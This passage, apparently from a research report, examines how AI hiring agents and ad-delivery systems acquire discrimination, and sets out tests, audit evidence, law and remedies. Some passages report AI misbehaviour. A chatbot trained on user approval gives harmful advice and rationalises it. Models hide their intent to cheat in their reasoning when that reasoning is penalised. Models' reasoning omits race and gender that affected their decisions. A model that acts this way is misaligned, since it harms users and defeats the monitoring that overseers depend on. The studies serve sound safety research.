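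Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, did the preference training themselves, so they knew exactly how their checkpoints differed. They measured how strongly a model associates various traits with African American English compared with standard American English, and repeated the test with explicit racial terms. Training Llama 3 8B on ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness shifted the average association by 0.175 for the dialect and 0.365 for racial terms on a logarithmic scale, although the measure for racial terms is much noisier. When supervised fine-tuning came before the preference training, the shifts were only 0.053 and 0.032.

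Barnhart and colleagues tried three training methods, including one in which a reward model scored the model's own answers. None of them changed the overall pattern for dialect, in which the model linked both very good and very bad traits with African American English. But the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, which may have limited how much the model could change.

Researchers can also guess when a bias arose by rewording the question, which takes fewer resources than retraining the agent. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly, not choices about groups of people. They called a repeated answer "deep" if the model still gave it when the same question came up in everyday scenarios, and "shallow" if it did not.

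| OLMo 3 7B after this stage | Questions with a deep bias | Questions with a shallow bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 12.6% | 38.9% |

The pretrained model's favourite answer matched 21 percent of the fine-tuned model's least deep biases and 62 percent of its deepest. If the same holds for hiring, a preference for A that survives many rewordings of the vacancy is more likely to come from pretraining. This is far from certain, because 38 percent of the deepest biases did not match, and a reward that favoured A in every kind of vacancy could presumably teach a deep bias too.

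### Retraining with a different link between group and reward

A checkpoint comparison shows when a bias appeared, but a reward can also sustain an existing bias. To find out what the reward contributes, the company can train several new copies from the last checkpoint before reward training. Some get the original reward, some get a reward unrelated to group, and some get a reward that favours B as much as the original favoured A.

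| Source of the original lean toward A | New copies, no link | New copies, link reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned from a real difference in reward | No lean on average | Lean toward B |
| False belief from too few trials | Leans that differ between copies | Mostly toward B |
| Copied from human decisions | Lean toward A | Lean toward A at first, then toward B if the agent explores |

The time this takes depends heavily on how much the agent explores. Suppose the simple hiring agent inherits estimates that 70 percent of A hires and 50 percent of B hires turn out well, and gives each estimate the weight of 20 past hires. In the new training, the actual rates are 60 percent for A and 70 percent for B. An agent that always hires from the group with the higher estimate will almost certainly never switch to B, because its estimate for A settles near 60 percent while its estimate for B stays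 at 50. An agent that chooses the group by coin toss for one vacancy in ten hires about one B applicant in every 20 vacancies. Its estimate for B overtakes the one for A after about 22 B hires, or 440 vacancies. At one vacancy a week, that takes more than eight years, so in practice the company would have to run the test on simulated hires or old records.

The starting point for retraining matters as much as the reward. If the company instead continues training the finished agent with the link reversed, a lean learned from the old reward will also persist at first. The test then measures how strongly the lean resists retraining and provides little evidence of its origin.

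The boat-race study by Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues comes close to this design for learned discrimination, because its agents discriminated more when colour was more strongly linked to rowing. But the agents had no human data to copy, so the study could not show how an inherited bias would respond.

Barnhart and colleagues started from a model with an inherited bias. They translated about 75,000 preference examples into African American English and trained Llama 3 on those instead of the originals. The associations moved somewhat toward that dialect, but the main pattern persisted. Because the better and worse answers were all in the dialect, the training increased the model's exposure to it without linking it to reward.

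The opposite test keeps the reward and changes the other data. Williams and colleagues trained their chatbot on simulated approval and tried mixing in standard safety examples. Even when these made up three quarters of the training data, the chatbot learned much of its harmful behaviour, as one would expect if the approval was causing it.

Retraining can mislead if the company removes only the obvious link. A reward that no longer depends on names may still depend on something correlated with them, such as a college or a neighbourhood, and the agent can learn to use that instead. A single retrained copy is also poor evidence because bias scores can vary by chance. Yahia and colleagues compared ten training runs that differed only in their random starting point, and scores for bias about physical appearance varied by 19 percentage points.

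### Changing the payoff without retraining

An agent can also keep discriminating after discrimination stops increasing its reward, because of how it stores what it has learned. Suppose workers from groups A and B both do good work 60 percent of the time. The agent gets a reward of 1 for good work and another 0.5 for a good customer rating, which 80 percent of A workers and 40 percent of B workers receive. An A hire is then worth 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 on average, and a B hire 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. The company now announces that ratings no longer count, so an average hire from either group is worth 0.6.

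An agent that uses model-free learning has stored only the totals, 1.0 and 0.8. These are cached values, which summarize past reward without recording what produced it. The announcement does not change them, so the agent keeps hiring from A. If its estimate for A averages 100 hires, it needs another 100 at the new rate before the average falls to 0.8 and it tries B again. If the company has frozen the agent's weights, the estimate cannot change and the agent will keep hiring from A.

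An agent that uses model-based learning, or planning, keeps separate estimates of how often each group does good work and how often it gets good ratings. It calculates the value of a hire from these estimates when it needs to decide. Once it learns that ratings are worth nothing, it calculates a value of 0.6 for both groups and no longer has a reason to favour A.

This distinction comes from research on animals and people. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues use it to discuss why their agents with memory discriminated less than those without. They write that model-free learning in the brain is associated with habits. Their experiment changed which rowers made good partners but not what the apples were worth, so it did not test for habit directly.

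Habit fits neither of the economists' categories. The agent with cached values gains nothing from choosing A, and it need not be wrong about anyone's work or ratings. Correct facts about the workers would not change its stored total, though one could call that total a false belief about reward. If B workers became slightly better and the agent still chose A, Becker's measure would show a taste, even though the payoff had only changed faster than the agent's estimates.

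To test for habit, the company first measures how much better a B finalist has to be before the agent chooses B. It then changes what an outcome is worth, without mentioning groups, and measures again before the agent sees any new results. If the agent plans, the required advantage should vanish when ratings stop counting and grow when they count double. An agent acting from habit will require the same advantage throughout, and so will one that copied a fixed rule from recruiters. The company can identify a habit this way, but can't tell whether it came from reward or from data.

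Language models complicate the test because they read the announcement as text. A model might drop its preference because news about customer ratings sounds like a hint about fairness. Making ratings count double helps to rule this out, since a model responding only to the hint would not favour A more. In Wu and colleagues' hiring game, a bonus for variety reduced sorting, which suggests that language models do respond to stated payoffs. A test for habit would introduce such a bonus only after the preference had formed.

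### Asking for the agent's estimates and correcting them

Bohren and colleagues separated taste from false belief by asking employers what they thought of each group and then telling them the truth. An evaluator can do the same with an agent, ideally asking both how often hires from each group do good work and how much reward they earn. If the agent prefers A workers because customers dislike B workers, its estimates for the two groups should be equal for work and unequal for reward. If it has a false belief about B workers, its estimate of their work should be too low, and correct figures should shrink its preference for A. If the belief is accurate, the figures will only confirm it.

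The company doesn't need to question the simple hiring agent. It can read the agent's estimate for B, change it from 0.33 to 0.60 and see whom the agent hires next. A language model has no such entry to change, and the estimate it gives is just more text. The model may have learned to answer that the groups are equally good, and still choose A for some other reason.

One check is to give the model group figures that are too high in some trials and too low in others. If its choices depend on its estimates of the groups, they should shift with the figures in both directions, by about the amount that its weighting of test scores implies. In Aigner and Cain's formula, with a test reliability of 0.5, raising a group's average by ten points raises the prediction for each member by five. A model whose choices shift much more than its own weighting implies is probably responding to something else,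 such as the suggestion that it has been unfair. A model whose choices don't shift at all may be following a habit or ignoring the figures.

### Group representations inside the network

As a network processes a résumé, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a concept such as race, then change the activations along that direction to see whether the decision changes.

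Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this for hiring. They averaged the activations for texts about white people and texts about Black people and took the difference, after rescaling, as the direction u. For any new list of activations v, they then set the component along u to the midpoint m between the two groups:

new v = v − (v·u − m)u

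If white candidates average 4 along this direction and Black candidates average 2, the edit moves every candidate to 3. The researchers did the same for gender.

The models in the study looked fair in a simple test but sometimes became biased when the prompt described a real company. With a description of Meta's culture, for example, Mistral Small's preference for interviewing Black candidates grew from 2 to 11 percentage points, despite instructions not to discriminate. The edit kept bias below 2.5 points in every setting and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to a candidate's race was their college, although the direction used for the edit came from separate short texts with names and explicit labels.

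This is strong evidence that the networks' representation of race caused the unequal decisions, but it doesn't show why race mattered. An accurate belief, a false belief and a copied habit all depend on some representation of the group, so the edit disables all three.

An internal measure of competence comes closer to a belief. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) defines a direction in a model's activations as the difference between its average activations for sentences by self-described experts and for sentences by novices. Pushing the activations along this direction changed hiring decisions. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, normally recommended 50 percent of candidates for an IT job, but it recommended 75 percent when the researchers pushed toward expertise and 25 percent when they pushed the other way.

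Fuentes and Mueller found that candidates' race and gender affected these internal scores even though hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups. They conclude that behavioural tests can miss biases inside a model. That seems right, but making a large artificial change along a direction shows only that the direction can influence decisions, and the natural differences between groups may have been too small to affect them. The meaning of the score is also uncertain, since rejected candidates in Llama 3 8B often had higher competence scores than accepted ones.

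Combining the two methods would be more informative. The company could set the agent's internal competence score to the same value for both finalists without changing its representation of group. If the preference for A disappeared, it probably worked through something like a low estimate of B. If the preference remained, a more direct rule would be more likely. Repeating the test on checkpoints from before and after reward training would help show when that mechanism arose.

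Yahia and colleagues have compared the internals of different checkpoints for stereotypes. They scrambled the word that names the group, which weakens the model's preference for the stereotyped sentence, then restored the original activations at one point in the network. The share of the preference that returns measures how much that point contributes:

share recovered = (restored − scrambled) / (original − scrambled)

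If the preference is 0.20 originally, 0.05 after scrambling and 0.14 after the repair, the repair restores 0.09 of the 0.15 lost, a share of 0.6. The repair can also use activations from a different checkpoint of the same model. In three small models, activations from the pretrained version worked about as well in the finished version as its own did, and the reverse was also true. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) likewise found almost no change in where bias is located in OLMo 3 7B across eight checkpoints of its later training.

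These results support the view that stereotypes come from pretraining and largely survive later training. They are compatible with the doubling of OLMo's age penalty, because a model can keep the same associations and rely on them more when it makes decisions. An unchanged representation therefore does not rule out the reward as a cause of discrimination, since an agent that learns from reward to favour A would probably use the representation of A that it already has.

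### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can omit race and gender even when they affect the decision, so it does not settle the question of motive. Karvonen and Marks used keyword searches and a second language model to look for mentions of race or gender in the reasoning of models whose decisions were measurably biased, and found none. They then examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained with rewards to reason, changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed. Its reasoning mentioned neither in any of those cases.

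The experiment by Williams and colleagues is a useful check on written reasoning because the chatbot is known to have learned its behaviour from the approval of simulated users. When the researchers let the chatbot reason privately before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. It gave similar justifications when they asked it to explain its advice afterwards. The chatbot wrote no reasoning during training, so the training on approval distorted its reasoning without ever rewarding it directly. An analyst who believed these explanations would conclude that the chatbot was mistaken about what helps people, and would miss the role of the reward. The researchers judged the reasoning by reading it and did not count how often each pattern occurred.

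Developers can make this evidence less reliable by penalizing what a model writes. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that penalizing a model for reasoning about cheating could teach it to hide its intent while still cheating. They advise against putting strong pressure on written reasoning. The cheating did not involve discrimination between groups, but a company that penalized its hiring agent for mentioning group B could plausibly get the same result and lose one of the few signs that group membership was affecting decisions.

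Reasoning that does mention a group is more useful, because the company can test it. If the agent writes that earlier B hires went badly, the company can delete those results from its record and see whether the choice changes.

Tools that translate a network's activations into text may eventually explain a model's behavior better than the model's own account does. Before relying on such a tool to find the source of discrimination, a company could test it on two agents built for the purpose, one trained to copy biased recruiters and one that learned the same preference from reward. If the tool could not distinguish between them, the company would have little reason to trust its results on the real agent.

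## Evidence from job advertising and applicant screening

Outsiders can rarely retrain a company's system or inspect its network, but they can buy ads on a platform and record who sees them, and occasionally a vendor shares its records. Both approaches have found large disparities in systems that employers use. Ad platforms optimize for cheap views and clicks, so they may show an ad to a skewed audience because that earns them the most. The screening models described below learned from examples of existing employees, so their disparities are more likely to have been copied from those examples.

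### Why fewer women saw a science-careers ad

When someone opens Facebook, advertisers compete in an automatic auction to show that person an ad. Facebook shows the ad with the highest "total value", which combines the advertiser's bid, how often people respond to the ad, and how relevant Facebook expects this user to find it. The advertiser chooses an audience, but Facebook decides who in that audience sees the ad.

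Lambrecht and Tucker (2018), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, ran an ad in 191 countries for a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and maths. They asked Facebook to show it to both men and women and at first offered up to 20 cents per click.

| Age | Times men saw the ad | Times women saw the ad | Men's click rate | Women's click rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–24 | 746,719 | 649,590 | 0.15% | 0.18% |
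| 25–34 | 662,996 | 495,996 | 0.13% | 0.15% |
| 35–44 | 412,457 | 283,596 | 0.12% | 0.17% |
| 45–54 | 307,701 | 224,809 | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 55–64 | 209,608 | 176,454 | 0.15% | 0.21% |
| 65 and over | 192,317 | 153,470 | 0.16% | 0.21% |

Overall, Facebook showed the ad to men 28 percent more often than to women. Women of every age were more likely to click on it, so an algorithm that only maximized clicks should have favoured them. The platform did not have fewer women than men, either. The gap was also unrelated to each country's level of female education, female employment or general inequality, which is evidence against the algorithm having learned local attitudes.

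Lambrecht and Tucker concluded that women saw the ad less often because they cost more to reach. Women make many household purchases, so retailers bid more for their attention. Suppose the careers site bids 20 cents, while a shampoo maker bids 25 cents for a woman and 15 cents for a man. If the ads are otherwise equal, the careers ad reaches only the man. Nobody in this example thinks women are unsuited to science, and the careers site's bid doesn't depend on the viewer's sex.

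This reverses Becker's argument that an unprejudiced firm profits by hiring the cheaper group. Here the more expensive group misses out, and an advertiser who wants to reach women and men equally has to pay extra.

Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men* reports that a click on Facebook cost about 12 cents for either sex, and a tiny fraction of a cent more for women. This small difference doesn't rule out price as an explanation for the gap, because an advertiser pays only in the auctions it wins. The average therefore leaves out the women who were too expensive to reach, which is another case of the selective labels problem. Marginal Revolution's *They modeled this* (2021) quotes figures for a repeat on Twitter that work out to about 60 cents per thousand views for men and 70 cents for women.

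In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested the cost explanation by running identical ads on Facebook with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was more than 55 percent male at very low budgets and less than 45 percent male at high ones. Since only the budget differed, cost alone can skew an audience.

However, cost may not fully explain the result for the careers ad, because comparing countries would not reveal a stereotype that Facebook's algorithm applied everywhere. A French experiment, *STEM and teens* (Cecere, Jean and colleagues, 2019), also found a gap that clicks do not explain. It ran 101 simultaneous campaigns, one for each high school. Girls received 24 fewer views than boys on average, even though girls aged 18 and 19 were more likely to click.

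### What the platform predicts from an ad's content

Ali and colleagues also kept the budget and target audience fixed and changed the ad. A bodybuilding ad reached an audience that was over 75 percent male, and a cosmetics ad reached one that was over 90 percent female. Most of this difference came from the picture. When the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the audiences reversed within an hour, with no significant change in how often men or women clicked.

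To find out whether Facebook was reacting to viewers or to the picture itself, researchers made ad pictures 98 percent transparent. Viewers saw a blank white square, but software could still read the image. Among all US users, the audience was about 60 percent men for pictures with stereotypically male themes and about 45 percent men for those with female themes, whether or not people could see the pictures. Viewers cannot have responded differently to pictures they could not see, so Facebook must have predicted from the image who would be interested.

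Here the prediction could not help, because all the viewers saw the same blank square. Facebook's system applied an old association where it no longer helped, like the rowing agents that kept choosing by colour after colour stopped mattering. The experiment doesn't show where the association came from. The system may have learned it from clicks on ads it had delivered earlier, or developers may have trained it on human-labelled data.

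Ali and colleagues advertised eleven kinds of job on Facebook at the same time, with the same target audience and budget. The ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 percent male and 72 percent white. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85 percent female, and the audience for taxi jobs was 75 percent Black. All the ads faced the same rival bids, so competition from other advertisers does not explain why their audiences differed. But Facebook could still argue that it was showing each ad to the people best qualified for the job.

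### Similar jobs at different employers

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, tested that argument with pairs of employers that offer similar jobs but have different shares of women on their staff.

| Job | Employer expected to draw men | Employer expected to draw women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers are men) | Instacart (over half of drivers are women) |
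| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff are women) | Netflix (35% of technical staff are women) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (women hold 17.9% of sales jobs at car dealers) | Reeds Jewelers (women hold 62% of sales jobs at jewellers) |

Delivering pizza and delivering groceries require about the same qualifications, so if a platform considers only qualifications, ads for the two jobs should reach similar shares of women. The researchers ran each pair of ads at the same time on Facebook and LinkedIn, with neutral pictures and wording, and repeated the test on three audiences that were roughly half female.

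On Facebook, the audiences differed in the expected direction in all nine comparisons. On LinkedIn, only one of nine showed a significant difference. Nine tests at the usual 5 percent level have a 37 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm, so that one result is weak evidence of a difference. However, the LinkedIn samples were small enough to miss a gap of about six percentage points.

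Imana and colleagues set these ads to reach people likely to apply. They then repeated the Facebook tests with the ads set only to reach as many people as possible. The gaps shrank but remained significant in seven of nine comparisons. The advertiser's choice of goal therefore seems to contribute to the skew, but Facebook's delivery system produces much of it.

The paired ads make differences in qualifications an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out differences in interest. Women may be more likely to click on an Instacart ad, perhaps because they know other women who drive for the company. In that case, Facebook's system would be engaging in statistical discrimination based on accurate predictions of clicks. Alternatively, the system may have copied a pattern from old data even though the pattern no longer holds. To separate these explanations, Facebook could show both ads to randomly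 chosen people and compare men's and women's responses. Meta, Facebook's owner, has since changed how it delivers such ads, so these results describe an earlier system.

### Slow learning about rare names

Of these advertising studies, Lambrecht and Tucker's *Apparent Algorithmic Discrimination and Real-Time Algorithmic Learning in Digital Search Advertising* (2024) has the clearest evidence that a disparity came from an algorithm's own learning. The researchers placed ads on Google next to searches for 865 full names common among either Black or white Americans. After six weeks, Google had shown the ads significantly more often next to the Black names, although people were almost equally likely to click on them for both groups of names.

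Google needs a certain number of views to judge an ad's quality, and it usually dropped these ads once it had judged it to be low. People search for each of the Black names less often, so Google took longer to judge the ads and kept showing them in the meantime. Lambrecht and Tucker give the example of an algorithm that needs 100 views from each group to reject an ad. If one group has 300 people and the other 3,000, a third of the small group sees the bad ad but only 3 percent of the large one.

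The hiring agent stopped exploring group B too early, whereas Google's algorithm explored for longer with the rarer names. Exploration can therefore also harm a small group, by exposing a larger share of its members to the algorithm's mistakes.

### Four million job applications

The largest study of applicant screening examined pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants with online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

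Applicants play 12 or 16 games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks, altruism and planning ability. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted anything above 0.5 as a recommendation. Employers probably reject most of the 42 percent whom the models do not recommend, since a position attracts 2,404 applications on average.

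American enforcement agencies generally suspect "adverse impact" when one group's selection rate is below four fifths of the most successful group's rate. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants, 53.3 percent of Asian applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants, so none of these rates fell below the threshold. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found many where a group's rate did fall below it and the difference was statistically significant.

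| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's members who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most successful one there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The extra recommendations in the last row equal 7.5 percent of all applications from Black applicants and 3.8 percent of those from Asian applicants. The 25.9 percent does not mean that the models wrongly rejected a quarter of Black applications.

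Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) explains how pooling results across jobs can hide disparities, using the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose it recommends 80 percent of Black applicants and 40 percent of white applicants for the warehouse, and the reverse for finance. If each job attracts equal numbers from both groups, the pooled rate is 60 percent for each group. In the pymetrics data, disparities seldom cancelled out like this. Only 4 positions had adverse impact against white applicants, compared with 82 against Black applicants, an imbalance that is unlikely to be due to chance. Pooling mostly diluted large gaps at some positions with small gaps at others.

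### Why the source remains unclear

The models learned to recommend people who play the games like current staff. If recruiters had hired few Black workers, and groups differ in how they play, a model could reproduce the recruiters' preferences without seeing anyone's race, which would be inherited data bias. Learned discrimination is not the obvious explanation, because the models were not trained on rewards from their own recommendations.

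The company tried to remove bias from each model before using it, but a model that treats groups alike in a test sample may not do so among applicants for a particular job. Alternatively, the games may measure something the job requires, and applicants from different groups may differ in it. The disparity would then reflect accurate prediction.

Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' ability or of how well the models predict performance, so they could not run an outcome test. One of them, the Stanford computer scientist Dan Jurafsky, says in Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* that "we don't know what is causing these disparities". Harver, which owns the vendor, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*).

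The vendor's training files could help show whether the model copied the disparities from its examples. Copying would be a more likely explanation if disparities were largest where the example employees included the fewest Black workers. The files might also reveal a feedback loop. A model's recommendations influence who gets hired, so if the vendor later uses those hires as new examples, the model will learn partly from its own recommendations.

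### When one system screens for many employers

Suppose five employers each wrongly reject a capable applicant 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject her is about 1 in 3,000. If they all use the same model and it makes the same error each time, the chance is 1 in 5. Capable applicants receive an average of one wrongful rejection each in both cases, but the shared model concentrates the rejections on the same people. Those people can't escape one employer's bias by applying to another, which workers can do in Becker's theory.

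Bommasani and colleagues found 42 pymetrics models in use at more than one company. Even different models draw on the same games, and pymetrics reuses an applicant's results for 330 days. Among people with four applications, 10 percent received no recommendation. If every position rejected 41.8 percent of applicants independently, the figure would be about 3 percent. The researchers also calculated a more careful baseline from each position's own rejection rate, and still found more people rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce. Among people with ten applications, 4 percent received no recommendation, but that is only about 21 of 522 people.

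The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 models, and the least successful applicant passed 52. But people apply to a limited range of jobs. When the simulation used only jobs related to those each person had applied for, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

The evidence that the shared vendor caused this pattern is weaker. Applicants differ in ability, so even employers who judge independently will often reject the same people. Bommasani and colleagues point out that rejections in the 83,000-application audit by Kline and colleagues matched the independent baseline. But those applications were fictitious and designed to be about equally appealing, so employers' decisions had little reason to agree. A better comparison would follow real applicants across employers that use unrelated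 screening methods.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether being screened out everywhere matters beyond leaving someone without a job. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote the pymetrics study, argues that excluded people could reasonably object if a feasible, cheap alternative would reduce such exclusion. The alternative would have to do more than shift the exclusion to other people. If the number of vacancies is fixed, using varied algorithms would not create more jobs, but it might prevent one persistent error from keeping the same person out of work for years.

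Comparing employers can also help show where a bias came from. If many employers use copies of one language model, every copy has any bias in the model's weights. A bias that each copy forms from its own early hires should vary between employers, as it varied between conversations in Wu and colleagues' hiring game. But every copy could also learn the same bias from customers who share a prejudice, so finding the same bias across employers would not by itself prove that it was inherited.

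### A profitable disparity can still be unlawful

American employment law, mainly Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone differently because of race, sex or another protected trait. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately disadvantages a protected group, even if no one intended it to.

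Neither category depends on whether discrimination is profitable. In *Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that women's longer average lifespan did not justify an employer requiring them to pay more into a pension fund. The belief about women was accurate, and their pensions did cost the fund more on average, but the employer was still treating individuals according to their sex.

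Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, describe how a disparate impact case proceeds. The plaintiffs must first show, usually with statistics, that a practice disproportionately screens out a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity, but still loses if a less discriminatory alternative would meet its needs.

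The four-fifths ratio is only a rule of thumb for deciding what to investigate. Raghavan and Kim compare a firm that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women with one that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. Both have a ratio of 0.67, but at the second firm, hiring one more woman and one fewer man would reverse the result. Courts therefore usually look at statistical significance as well.

The source of a disparity can matter to the employer's defence. If a screening test disadvantages a group but predicts good work, the employer has an argument for business necessity. The argument is much weaker if the system copied old recruiters' preferences or learned from a few unlucky hires, because the disparity is then unrelated to how well people do the work. Customers' dislike of a group may also lower an agent's reward without making workers from that group any less able to do the job. The pymetrics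 data can support the first step of a case, but they cannot show whether the models are job-related or whether a fairer alternative exists. The fairness-improvability test described earlier addresses that last question, but it needs data on outcomes.

### Whose intent?

Intent is a difficult standard to apply to an optimizer. A court can question a manager or read the manager's emails, but with an agent it can examine only the weights and the reward. An audit can prove that a decision depended on group membership without showing that anyone wanted it to. In the case of the science-careers ad, delivery may not even have depended on sex. The advertiser asked for the ad to be shown to both sexes, the platform looked for cheap clicks, and rival advertisers wanted to sell their products. Lambrecht and Tucker add that publishing the code would have helped little, because it would probably have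 revealed only an effort to minimize cost.

They also tried to correct the disparate impact by running separate campaigns for men and women. The platform refused because federal law prohibits employers from targeting a job ad at one sex, which is a form of disparate treatment.

Responsibility is uncertain too. Imana and colleagues note that Title VII may not cover ad platforms, and that a platform might claim immunity under Section 230, which shields websites from liability for other people's content. They argue that a platform is responsible if the skew persists when the advertiser asks only for as many viewers as possible, as happened on Facebook. Title VII lets employers advertise according to genuine occupational qualifications, but the paired ads make that a poor defence here.

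### The rules in 2026

In the United States, a 2025 executive order, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", put disparate impact liability under federal scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2026 that its effect on employment law was still unclear. The order cannot repeal Title VII, which Congress amended in 1991 to cover disparate impact explicitly. Private plaintiffs and civil rights groups have brought most of the cases that shaped this area of law, so employers could still face lawsuits if federal agencies stop pursuing such claims.

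New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but employers have considerable discretion over whether it applies to them. The city's guidance also appears to let auditors pool data from different positions and employers. Pooling of this kind hid the disparities in the pymetrics data.

European Union law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. An employer can justify indirect discrimination only if the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The EU's AI Act also treats systems that target job ads or filter applications as high-risk, which gives their providers and users extra duties. As of May 2026, those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, although the European Commission had proposed postponing them.

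## Which remedies work for which source

Most remedies economists have proposed for discrimination have a counterpart for agents. For example, requiring employers to hire from a neglected group resembles making an agent explore, and taxing discrimination resembles changing an agent's reward. Researchers have tried several of these counterparts, mostly in simulations, and whether one works depends heavily on why the agent was discriminating.

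### Competition

Becker expected competition to reduce employers' costly taste for discrimination. Training agents to maximize reward puts similar pressure on them, and companies can also replace an agent that earns less than its rivals.

The same pressure spreads discrimination that raises reward. Suppose three kinds of hiring agent start with equal market shares, and each kind's share grows in proportion to its reward per hire. The first copied a preference for A that lowers its reward, and it earns 0.66. The second ignores group membership and earns 0.70. The third has learned that customers dislike B workers and earns 0.72 by avoiding them. After 50 rounds, the first kind has about 1 percent of the market, the second 19 percent and the third almost 80 percent.

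This selection occurred within a single system when Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on simulated approval. The chatbot began giving harmful replies within a few rounds of training. The researchers tested the version with the highest approval because a developer would normally choose it.

Competition also does little to correct false beliefs. If A and B workers are equally good, an agent that never hires from B may earn as much as its rivals. In the market that Komiyama and Noda model, excluding the minority does lower the skill of the workers firms hire, but all the firms learn from the same hiring record and make the same mistake, so no better-informed rival can take their business.

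### Hiding group membership

An agent that cannot tell which group an applicant belongs to cannot apply a rule that depends on the group. Hiding the group can also prevent false beliefs. The simple hiring agent keeps separate estimates for A and B. If it couldn't tell the groups apart, it would keep a single estimate, and later results would soon dilute the effect of three unlucky B hires.

Hiding information can fail as a remedy because people and agents look for substitutes. Many American states and cities have passed "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms but leave race visible. Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after such laws took effect. Among employers that had asked about records,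 white applicants received 7 percent more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the question was removed and 43 percent more afterward.

Doleac and Hansen (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, compared places that adopted these laws at different times and found that the laws lowered employment among young Black men without college degrees by 3.4 percentage points. Burton and Wasser later found a similar drop in the same survey but no clear effect in a larger one, so the evidence about employment is weaker than the evidence about callbacks.

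Statistical discrimination explains the callbacks well. Suppose 10 percent of white applicants and 30 percent of Black applicants have a criminal record. An employer who can see the records may reject those applicants and treat everyone else alike, but one who cannot see them may avoid Black applicants in general, including the 70 percent who have no record.

Agents can also do the reverse and infer a hidden group from individual details. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe an earlier audit of Facebook's Special Ad Audiences. Facebook built this tool to find people similar to an advertiser's existing customers without explicitly using attributes such as age and gender, but the audiences were still skewed. The hiring models that Karvonen and Marks studied also responded to race when a candidate's college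 was the only clue to it.

Hiding group membership from the agent is most promising when the agent has copied a rule from biased data and that rule depends on an explicit group label. If distinguishing between groups still earns reward, further training can teach the agent to use a proxy for the label. A company that deletes group membership from all its records also loses the means to detect this discrimination.

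### Better information about individuals

In Aigner and Cain's formula, a more reliable test reduces the weight on the group average. Better information about individuals should therefore reduce statistical discrimination, whether or not the beliefs behind it are accurate, but do little about discrimination based on taste.

Wu and colleagues tried adding information in their refugee version of the hiring game, where language models chose which of four people from different ethnic groups to settle in a city. Without the added information, the stratification index averaged 1.13 out of 2.

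| Details added about each person | Average fall in the index |
| --- | --- |
| Age | 0.43 |
| Education | 0.59 |
| Age and education | 0.70 |
| Hair colour | 0.25 |
| Tattoo shape | 0.44 |
| Hair colour and tattoo shape | 0.42 |

Tattoo shape helped as much as age, which complicates Wu and colleagues' conclusion that relevant details help more than irrelevant ones. The researchers assigned all these details at random, and apparently none of them affected success. The details gave the models something other than ethnicity to which they could attribute good and bad results, but no better evidence about anyone's prospects.

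Because the index measures sorting only by ethnic group, the models may have begun to sort people by age or education instead. A proper test of this remedy would add details that do predict success and measure sorting on every attribute. The remedy might still not work on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, whose indexes stayed around 0.7 when details were added.

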